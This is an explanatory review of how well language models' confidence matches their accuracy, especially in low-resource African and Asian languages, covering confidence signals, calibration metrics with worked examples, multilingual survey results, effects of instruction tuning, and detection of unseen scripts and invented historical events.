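# Calibration of language models' uncertainty on unfamiliar and low-resource input

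## What does it mean for a language model's uncertainty to be calibrated?

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated system that attaches 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers gets about 800 of them right. Calibration matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they write equally fluent text whether or not it is true. With reliable confidence figures, a clinic or a tax office could let the model handle the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to a person or another system, a practice researchers call deferral.

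Developers train language models mostly on text in English and a few other languages. Yet they increasingly propose these models for education, health information and government services in African languages. Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that confidently wrong answers in these settings can do real harm. A question in Wolof is out-of-distribution input for a model trained mostly on English, meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A model whose confidence is well calibrated on English exam questions may be badly calibrated on the same questions in Wolof, and there may be no sign of this in its output.

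Most published measurements come from freely downloadable models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most use multiple-choice or classification tasks, which a computer can mark. It is often unclear how well these measurements apply to the largest commercial systems or to long free-form answers.

### From text to a confidence signal

A language model operates on tokens. A tokeniser, a separate program, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary: whole words, fragments of words, single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

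p(token j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A language model gives every possible next token a positive probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop in more detail. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. The probability therefore measures how likely a token is to come next, and reflects truth only indirectly, to the extent that true continuations were common in the training data.

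An image classifier produces one distribution over a fixed list of labels, and its top probability is an obvious measure of confidence. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) stress in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a language model produces a new distribution at every step, so someone has to choose how to get one number for a whole answer. A confidence signal is any number that people take as the chance that the answer is right, and there are several.

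Token probability comes directly from the output layer. For multiple-choice questions, Grimbly takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If A, B, C and D get 0.42, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens, the confidence in A is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. For answers of several tokens, multiplying the token probabilities lowers the score of longer answers. A one-token answer at 0.9 scores 0.9, while four tokens at 0.9 each score 0.66. Taking the geometric mean instead brings the four-token answer back to 0.9. The choice of method matters more in languages such as Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, which tokenisers cut into roughly three to four times as many tokens as English, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

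Companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalised confidence". They asked 15 commercial models for an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100. This method works with any model, but the score is itself generated text, and they caution that it may partly reflect the framing of the prompt.

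Self-consistency estimates confidence without access to probabilities or a stated confidence score. Grimbly samples ten answers to the same question and takes the share that agree with the most common one, so seven Bs out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. But a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. For this reason, some researchers compare answers across models instead, since different models often make different mistakes. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes this as a remedy for consistent mistakes, though comparing models doesn't reveal errors they all share.

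Published comparisons conflict over which uncertainty signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers the explanation that the best signal can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that "the model is overconfident" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

### Scoring a signal against right and wrong answers

Calibration belongs to a set of answers. A single answer at 70% is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 70% was a mistake. The standard measure, expected calibration error or ECE, therefore sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

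ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For example, a model might give 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and another 50 with a confidence of 0.6. If 35 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the accuracies are 0.7 and 0.6. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.2 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, and each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

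The result depends on the choice of bins. If 40 of the lower 50 had been right, that bin would be underconfident by 0.2 and the ECE would be 0.20. Merging the two bins would make mean confidence and accuracy both 0.75, so the ECE would be zero. Grimbly uses fifteen bins with equal numbers of answers, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

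The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (confidence_i − outcome_i)²

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The 100 answers above score 0.245.

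Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Neither number isolates it, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which make 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 700 pairs, the wrong answer in 450, and the two tie in 1,125. The AUROC is therefore (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.555, which is only slightly better than chance.

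For deferral, the most practical summary is a curve that plots the error rate among the questions the system answers (the selective error) against the share it answers (the answer rate), when it answers only those where it is most confident. In the example, the error is 35% when the system answers everything and 30% when it gives only its 50 most confident answers. A perfect ranking would have allowed 65 answers with no error.

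Papers on selective prediction, including Grimbly's, call the answer rate "coverage". In conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidate answers instead of one, "coverage" means the share of inputs whose set contains the true answer. From here on, "coverage" has only the conformal meaning, and "answer rate" means the share of inputs a system handles itself.

| Case | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Selective error at a 50% answer rate |
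|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers at 0.9 (35 right), 50 at 0.6 (30 right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 30% |
| The same answers, with 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 | 30% |
| 30% of answers right, 0.3 reported for every one | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 70% |

Lowering the inflated 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error but does not change how the answers are ranked by confidence. Any adjustment that preserves this ranking cannot help a system decide which questions to defer.

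The bottom row is Grimbly's example of a model that is 30% accurate and reports 30% confidence on every item. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to trust one answer over another. Valdenegro-Toro's textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists constant confidence among the ways to cheat a calibration test. This row also has the best Brier score of the three. A constant forecast equal to the accuracy a scores a(1 − a), which shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. Comparing Brier scores between English and a language in which the model is much less accurate can therefore mislead.

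The Brier score also gives only weak support to the main result of *ConfidenceBench*, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On 200 English multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest (best) Brier score, but both models' Brier scores round to 0.103. A stronger finding is that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time.

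Recent models can also fail in the opposite way, ranking problems usefully but stating badly wrong probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and then had it try. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only 0.103 of them. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering "50%" every time. The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician with limited time would still do better to start with the highest-rated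 problems and ignore the stated probabilities.

### What one probability mixes together

A model can assign a middling probability for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the task itself. If the text reads "she tossed a fair coin and it landed on", further training can't justify a probability above 50% for "heads". *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on English and applied to a low-resource language.

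The training loss shows the split exactly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the average loss of a model that predicts q, when the true distribution of the next token is p, as

loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p‖q)]

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, and it remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the difference between q and p, and it is zero when the two match. If a model gives 50% both for the coin and for a yes-or-no question in Wolof that has a definite answer, its expected loss is one bit in each case. The whole bit is irreducible for the coin but reducible for the Wolof question, since a model that had learned the language and the fact would lose nothing. A user who sees only the 50% cannot tell whether a better model would help.

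Calibration does not separate them either. If the model gives 50% on a thousand such Wolof questions and gets 500 right, it is perfectly calibrated and has learned nothing useful about them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the general point with a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token in the language. It is fully calibrated, and it misses everything that the context could have supplied. Real models may not be so far from this pattern: recalibrating the next-token probabilities of 45 public models improved their loss by less than 0.34%, so almost none of what those models lacked was a calibration problem. (Good calibration of next tokens does not guarantee good calibration of answers, which is a different quantity.)

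The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin example implies. Someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict how it lands, so Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that the boundary exists only relative to a chosen model of the situation. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) counts the uncertainty in an ambiguous question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" as aleatoric because the question does not name the sport, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would call it reducible, since the system could ask which sport the user means. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that the definitions of epistemic uncertainty in use are not mathematically equivalent. Two papers that both report "epistemic uncertainty" may therefore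 have measured different things.

### Three tests of an epistemic estimate

Researchers can get a reference value for aleatoric uncertainty by asking, say, fifty people to label the same sentence and recording how often they disagree. Epistemic uncertainty has no reference value, because it depends on the model as well as the data. Even the true probability of each answer is normally unknown, since a dataset gives one label per input. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating short memos from templates with known probabilities, but the memos are much simpler than natural language. Other researchers have to test epistemic estimates indirectly, and there are three common ways to do so.

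Ordinary calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, as assessed with the measures above. It is the easiest test to run wherever labelled answers exist, but it gives the least information about where the uncertainty comes from. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter version for methods that output a spread of probabilities as well as an average. Suppose two groups of inputs both have an average prediction of 0.7, one with a narrow spread and one with a wide spread. Ordinary calibration requires 70% accuracy over the two groups together, while Hoarau's version requires it in each group.

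To test whether uncertainty rises on out-of-distribution input, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compute AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Researchers don't need correct answers to run this test, which makes it attractive for languages with little labelled data.

A model's uncertainty should fall as the amount of relevant training data grows. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on small non-language classifiers with three popular methods. These included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one model many times with random units switched off, and evidential learning, which trains the model to output its own amount of evidence. The estimates mostly fell with more data, with some clear exceptions. Fellaji and colleagues also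 argue that a larger model trained on the same data should show more epistemic uncertainty, because more versions of it fit the data, but in their experiments larger models showed less.

An uncertainty estimate can pass one of these tests and fail another. The predictor that always outputs overall token frequencies is calibrated on ordinary text, but its uncertainty is the same for every input, so it cannot rise on a new language. A rule that returns "uncertain" for any text outside the Latin alphabet would separate English from Amharic perfectly but would not help find the wrong answers within either language.

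Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method that best detected artificially corrupted images used the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training classes. On uncorrupted images, its scores did not distinguish the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. It was also the only method trained specifically to detect corruptions of that severity, and its advantage disappeared one severity level higher.

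A measure called "epistemic" does not necessarily pass the second test. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of five classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then added images of house numbers. Total uncertainty tended to be higher on the house numbers, but the part labelled epistemic in the standard formula was not systematically higher. These experiments show that a measure can pass one test and fail the other, but because they used images, they do not show how often this happens with language models. Still, a low ECE in Swahili does not show that a model can recognise a language it was not trained on.

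### Low-resource languages and kinds of shift

A language is low-resource when little usable text or labelled data exists for training models in it, regardless of how many people speak it. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* treats even widely spoken languages such as Hindi, Bangla and Urdu as lower-resource than English. The 16 African languages in Grimbly's study have little usable web text, and tokenisers also split them into more tokens than English for the same content. The first problem contributes to the second, because tokenisers usually reserve whole-word tokens for words that were frequent in their training text and split words from rarer languages into fragments.

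Input can differ from the training data in several ways. The *language* may be new while the alphabet is familiar, as with Wolof in Latin letters, or the *script* may be new. The *topic* may change, say from news to medicine. The input may contain a new *construct* (a concept or building block), such as an unfamiliar feature of a programming language. Sometimes only the *wording* changes, as in a paraphrase or a program with renamed variables.

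A script that is new to the model can go unnoticed with many current tokenisers. Older tokenisers replaced a character they lacked with an "unknown" marker, which engineers could count. With byte fallback, the tokeniser instead breaks the character into the raw bytes that encode it, so the marker never appears. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) examined TinyLlama, a small open model, on Odia, an Indian language with its own script. The unknown rate was 0.0%, but 93.6% of the tokens carried no lexical content. Training and evaluation ran without any warning.

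These changes also differ in whether they affect the right answer. Aldomà and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the input changes but the correct label stays the same, from semantic shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. Translating an exam question faithfully is covariate shift, because the correct option stays the same. Adopting a new labelling scheme that puts the same sentence in a different category is semantic shift. Real test sets seldom isolate one change. The professional translators who produced AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages, changed the language, necessarily the wording, and sometimes the script. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof versions were also translated by way of French. When confidence gets worse on such questions, we cannot tell from the scores alone which change was responsible.

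## How well calibrated are models in languages with little training data?

Researchers have compared calibration across languages since at least 2022 and have usually found it worse outside English. The size of the error differs a lot between models, and some models are overconfident in low-resource languages while others are underconfident.

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of four classification tasks and tested them in other languages. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 in English, 0.133 on average in the other languages and 0.191 in Swahili. Its calibration was also worst in Swahili when picking the more likely cause or effect of an event, with an ECE of 0.293 compared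 with 0.145 in English. No tested language had fewer resources than Swahili, but the two models support around 100 languages, many of which probably have even less text.

Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, put 1,000 trivia questions in six languages to a version of GPT-3.5 and had one native speaker per language judge how confident each answer sounded. In English, 99% of the answers sounded confident and 83% were right. In Hindi, all of them sounded confident and 13% were right. In Amharic, 72% were unintelligible and fewer than 1% were right. The model's token probabilities were somewhat more informative than its wording, correlating weakly to moderately with correctness in every language except Hindi. But readers see only the wording, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models* (2025) reports a high risk, across languages, that people rely on overconfident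 answers.

### Surveys of newer models

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters on 1,190 questions about given passages, with the same questions in 12 languages. The models had learned the task from English examples only. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 67.5% in English and 44% in the other languages, while expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073 in English and 0.180 in the others. Hindi and Arabic had the highest ECE, at about 0.21, and Spanish and Chinese had the lowest outside English, at 0.14.

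The error rate rose by 23 percentage points, or 70%, and ECE rose by 11 points, or 145%. Yang and colleagues point out that ECE rose more in relative terms, but this doesn't show that calibration suffered more than accuracy, because ECE started from a much lower level.

*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three confidence signals in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The signals were token probability, stated confidence, and P(True), which is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The questions covered trivia, mathematics, common sense and science. Averaged over signals and subjects, the ECE of GPT-3.5 was 0.23 in English, about 0.30 in French, Chinese and Japanese, and 0.41 in Thai. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was 0.23 in English and French and about 0.34 in the other three languages.

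AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 for both models in all five languages, so confidence separated correct from incorrect answers about as well in Thai as in English, even though it was further from actual accuracy in Thai. But none of the five is a low-resource language, and the pattern does not hold in wider surveys.

Xue and colleagues also wrote questions about the culture, history and geography of places where people speak each language. On these, Llama's token probabilities were usually most reliable when the question was in the matching language, such as Japanese for a question about Japan. When the model first chose the language that suited the question, its accuracy was 79.5% and its ECE was 0.10, compared with 77.7% and 0.12 for the best single language. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model's calibration in a language depends partly on the topic.

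The widest survey is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions that human translators had prepared. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele has reading-comprehension questions in 122 language variants. The confidence signal was the token probability of the chosen option. On MMMLU, with 1,000 questions per language, they got these averages:

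| Model | ECE, English | ECE, 14 other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.804 | 0.641 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.747 | 0.683 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.738 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.823 | 0.734 |
| Phi-4 | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.711 | 0.574 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.662 | 0.571 |
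| Olmo 3 7B | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.647 | 0.564 |

All eight models ranked their answers less well outside English, and seven had a higher ECE. The exception, Olmo 3, was badly calibrated in English too.

The averages include some languages in which a model was probably not producing option letters at all. Guessing among four options gives about 25% accuracy, but Mistral got 0.1% in Bengali and DeepSeek got 1.1% in Korean, which is too low to be bad luck. Some of the published ECE figures for such languages are also impossible, because ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. DeepSeek's Brier score in Yoruba was 0.049, which limits ECE to 0.22, but the published figure is 0.38. Zhou and colleagues themselves advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. The general pattern seems sound to us only for languages in which the models work, and the exact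 size of the gap is uncertain.

The Belebele results show the opposite problem, a good ECE that means very little. Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.8% of the English questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.040 and an AUROC of 0.879. In Wolof it answered 33.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.532. Its ECE is almost as good in Wolof as in English, but its confidence in Wolof is nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust, much like the constant 30% forecast in Grimbly's example. Several languages with far more training text had a much worse ECE. In Japanese, for example, the model answered 66.5% correctly with an ECE of 0.299.

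Across the Belebele languages, AUROC rose with the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web (rank correlation 0.66). The Brier score improved too (−0.59), but this is weaker evidence because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If the AUROC result holds for other models, the main problem in the lowest-resource languages is that confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and raising or lowering confidence overall would not fix that.

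### Why some models are overconfident and others underconfident

ECE has no sign, so it is the same whether confidence is too high or too low. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy gives the direction. Zhou and colleagues report both for Llama 3.1 8B on MMMLU:

| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.5 points |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 points |
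| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 points |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | −8.2 points |
| Bengali | 35.2% | 34.6% | −0.6 points |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 points |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 points |

Llama is underconfident in German, Japanese and Hindi. In Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba its mean confidence is close to its accuracy, mostly because both are near the 25% that guessing would give. Aya Expanse, which Cohere built for multilingual use, is overconfident in every language tested. Its mean confidence on MMMLU was 76.9% and its accuracy was 48.8%.

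Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the developers' priorities. Meta did most of Llama's later training, for helpfulness and safety, in English, so good calibration may not have carried over to other languages. Cohere aimed for wide language coverage and paid less attention to calibration. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied only the training priorities.

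Part of Llama's underconfidence may come from how confidence was measured. Zhou and colleagues define confidence as the largest of four option probabilities that add up to 1. The largest cannot be below 25%, but they report mean confidence of 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese. The model must have given some probability to tokens other than the four option letters, and the option probabilities must not have been rescaled to add up to 1. Measured confidence would then be lower when the model is uncertain about the answer format, even if it is not uncertain about the answer.

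Calibration also depends on the task and the confidence signal. The same Llama model was close to calibrated on Bengali exam questions by one signal, but by another it was strongly overconfident when Zhou and colleagues had it solve school mathematics problems step by step. In Bengali it solved 14% of the problems, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities gave an ECE of 0.733. In English it solved 66%, with an ECE of 0.189. This signal probably stays high because most tokens in a worked solution are predictable from the ones before, even when the solution is wrong. The model's stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 9, was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.304 in Bengali and 0.128 in English.

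P(True) had an ECE between about 0.10 and 0.17 in all eight languages of the mathematics test. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this apparent fairness across languages comes from the prompt, in which the question about whether the answer is correct is written in English. The model may respond mainly to that question and make little use of the text in a language such as Bengali.

### How instruction tuning raises confidence

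Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on example requests paired with good responses. Most of these examples are in English or other high-resource languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how such tuning affects models' confidence in languages that the examples leave out.

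They tuned three base models on public instruction datasets and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each in 42 languages. They scored each candidate answer by the probability the model gave it and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. For tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, the averages over all languages were:

| Model | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
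|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | ECE | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma2-2B | Accuracy | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| Mistral-7B | ECE | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | Accuracy | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

Gemma's expected calibration error (ECE) grew about sixfold, while its accuracy rose by less than five points. Calibration worsened much less in the two larger models, but with three models, each from a different developer, we cannot tell whether size was the reason.

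Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for questions in Yoruba, which is absent from the tuning data, and found that tuning raised confidence while accuracy stayed the same. The pattern was similar in Amharic, where Gemma's accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 28.1% after tuning on OpenHermes, while its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.187. In English, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 52.9% and ECE from 0.032 to 0.311, so tuning harmed calibration more than in Amharic but also improved accuracy more.

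Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns to match. In ordinary training, the correct token has a target of 1 and every other token has a target of 0. The loss keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the score of the correct token further above the rest. With label smoothing, the target for token k is

target_k = (1 − β) × [1 if k is correct, otherwise 0] + β / K

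where K is the number of possible tokens and β is a small smoothing rate. With four possibilities and β = 0.1, the correct one has a target of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. The loss is now lowest at 0.925, and a prediction of 0.99 is penalised for being too confident. Huang and colleagues show that the extra penalty closely tracks the average gap between the highest score and the other scores. The method needs no examples in Yoruba or Amharic, because it changes only how the model learns from the existing instruction data.

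Smoothing worked well on average and barely reduced accuracy, but results were less consistent in individual languages. When Huang and colleagues tuned Mistral on a different dataset, Alpaca, its ECE in Amharic rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 with β = 0.1 and 0.321 with β = 0.2, so anyone who needs a calibrated model in Amharic would still have to test it in that language.

Tuning can also improve calibration. On a second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, tuning Mistral on OpenHermes lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.132.

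Huang and colleagues base their explanation on theoretical work on models that combine images and text. According to this theory, accuracy and calibration on out-of-distribution input can both get worse when a model represents different inputs too similarly, and earlier studies had found that fine-tuning can make representations less varied. But Huang and colleagues did not measure the representations before and after tuning, so their explanation remains untested. It also doesn't fully fit the results, since accuracy mostly held steady or rose while calibration got worse. A simpler explanation is that training towards target probabilities of 1 teaches a model to give extreme probabilities in every language. The success of label smoothing is consistent with this but doesn't rule out the other explanation.

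These findings seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. Both studies tested instruction-tuned models on translated exam questions, but the instruction data differed because Zhou and colleagues used Meta's own tuned version. Rescaling may be a more important difference. Huang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the candidate answers to sum to one, which removes any uncertainty about the answer format and raises the reported confidence.

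### Possible causes of the gap

*Amount of training text* is the most obvious possible explanation for the differences between languages. For XLM-R, Ahuja and colleagues found that ECE's correlation with the logarithm of the amount of text per language was −0.80 and −0.85 on two tasks, but only −0.41 and −0.48 on the other two. Yang and colleagues found correlations from −0.31 to −0.72 for their five models. Two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models allow a closer comparison. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119. The difference in ECE between English and the other languages fell from 0.055 in Qwen2.5 to 0.016 in Qwen3. Qwen3 was also better calibrated in English, so other changes between the generations probably contributed.

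Distance from English predicts calibration at least as well as the amount of text in a language. In all five of Yang and colleagues' models, ECE correlated more strongly with grammatical difference from English (0.56 to 0.77) than with the amount of text. These models had learned the task from English examples, so a language far from English was also far from the task data. The result may not hold for models tuned in many languages. The correlations are also imprecise. With about a dozen languages, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.87. Languages that resemble English also tend to have more text, and neither study held one factor fixed to estimate the effect of the other.

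The relationship between script and calibration differs between models. Zhou and colleagues' averages count Swahili and Yoruba as non-Latin-script languages, although both use Latin letters. With these two languages regrouped and English left out, Llama's average ECE is 0.18 in Latin-script languages and 0.31 in the others. Aya's is slightly higher in Latin-script languages (0.28) than in the others (0.26), and its two best-calibrated languages are Japanese and Chinese. A non-Latin script therefore doesn't have to worsen calibration if the developers trained the model for it.

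None of these studies tested whether calibration depends on how finely the tokeniser splits a language. The nearest measure is Ahuja and colleagues' sub-word overlap, the share of vocabulary pieces that a language has in common with English. Its correlation with ECE ranged from −0.27 to −0.92 across the four tasks. But overlap does not measure the number of pieces per sentence, and a language that shares few pieces with English is usually distant from it in other ways too. A proper test would compare models that differ only in their tokeniser.

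Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. In Yang and colleagues' results, the large version of XLM-R was worse calibrated than the base version (ECE of 0.216 against 0.124), although they conclude that larger models are better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues found similar average ECEs on MMMLU for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (0.235) and the 8-billion version (0.224). They suspect that the network's final layer is responsible for the poor calibration, because confidence taken from slightly earlier layers was better calibrated in most languages other than English.

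Lower accuracy could also produce much of the gap by itself. If a model reports 70% confidence in every language but is right 70% of the time in English and 40% in Swahili, its ECE is zero in English and 0.30 in Swahili. Comparing whole benchmarks cannot separate this effect from a fault in the confidence signal, so Grimbly compared African languages with English on questions of equal difficulty.

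## Does a model notice a language or script it has never seen?

The languages surveyed so far have little training text, but most have some. Testing a model on a completely new language requires a full record of its training text, and few developers publish one. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early twentieth century. The training text was 1.56 billion tokens long and contained no English letters or Arabic numerals. The model has 318 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers measured whether unfamiliar input changed the model's probabilities and whether it changed what the model wrote.

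### Perplexity and byte fallback

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For a text of n tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(token_i | earlier tokens))

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Chen and colleagues computed perplexity on their prompts, so it measures how unusual the input was for the model, not whether its answer was right.

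The Classical Chinese model processes English letters through byte fallback, which breaks characters outside the vocabulary into raw bytes. None of the 16,000 tokens in its vocabulary is an English word, and each English letter takes one byte, so "cat" becomes three byte tokens, and the model assigns each a probability.

Chen and colleagues report these averages:

| Prompts | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
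| Ordinary Classical Chinese (the baseline) | 229 |
| Modern concepts in classical style | 570 |
| English | 28,129 |
| Classical Chinese mixed with English | 41,313 |
| Mathematical symbols | 45,377 |
| Real historical events | 31.3 |
| Invented historical events | 74.7 |
| Half-invented historical events | 132.8 |

Perplexity on English was 123 times the baseline and higher than 16,000, the perplexity of choosing at random among all the tokens in the vocabulary. It was this high because the bytes that encode English letters never occur inside a Chinese character, so these tokens never appeared in training, and training kept pushing their probabilities down. Perplexity would probably have been about as high on random strings of English letters.

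A new script may be harder to detect for a multilingual model, which has usually been trained on many byte tokens. In Odia, for example, every letter takes three bytes in UTF-8. The first byte is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. After a few words, a model can predict these two bytes fairly well without knowing any Odia, which lowers its perplexity. Perplexity may therefore not rise as sharply for every unseen script as it did in the English result.

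### Fluent text about things that never happened

False statements in a familiar language are much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real events from Chinese history, 92 about invented events and 92 that added an invented action to a real event. In one invented prompt, the Tang emperor Taizong orders a campaign against the Arab Empire. In a half-invented one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, which is true, and then presents the art of flying. Compared with real events, mean perplexity was 2.39 times higher for invented events and 4.24 times higher for half-invented ones.

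The model's probabilities therefore carry some information about which events are real. Chen and colleagues interpret this as knowledge of facts, because almost none of the complete real prompts appear in the training text. But parts of them do appear, and familiar phrases could explain much of the difference. For example, the phrase "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi" appears 40 times, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arabs never appears. The half-invented prompts may score highest simply because flying is unusual in a sentence about an examination.

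The scores also overlap. If they were normally distributed with the published means and spreads, the AUROC would be about 0.77 for telling invented events from real ones and about 0.85 for telling half-invented events from real ones. One invented prompt, in which a star falls on the Song capital and turns into a giant, had a perplexity of 21.7, while a real one about a Tang campaign against the Turks had a perplexity of 27.1.

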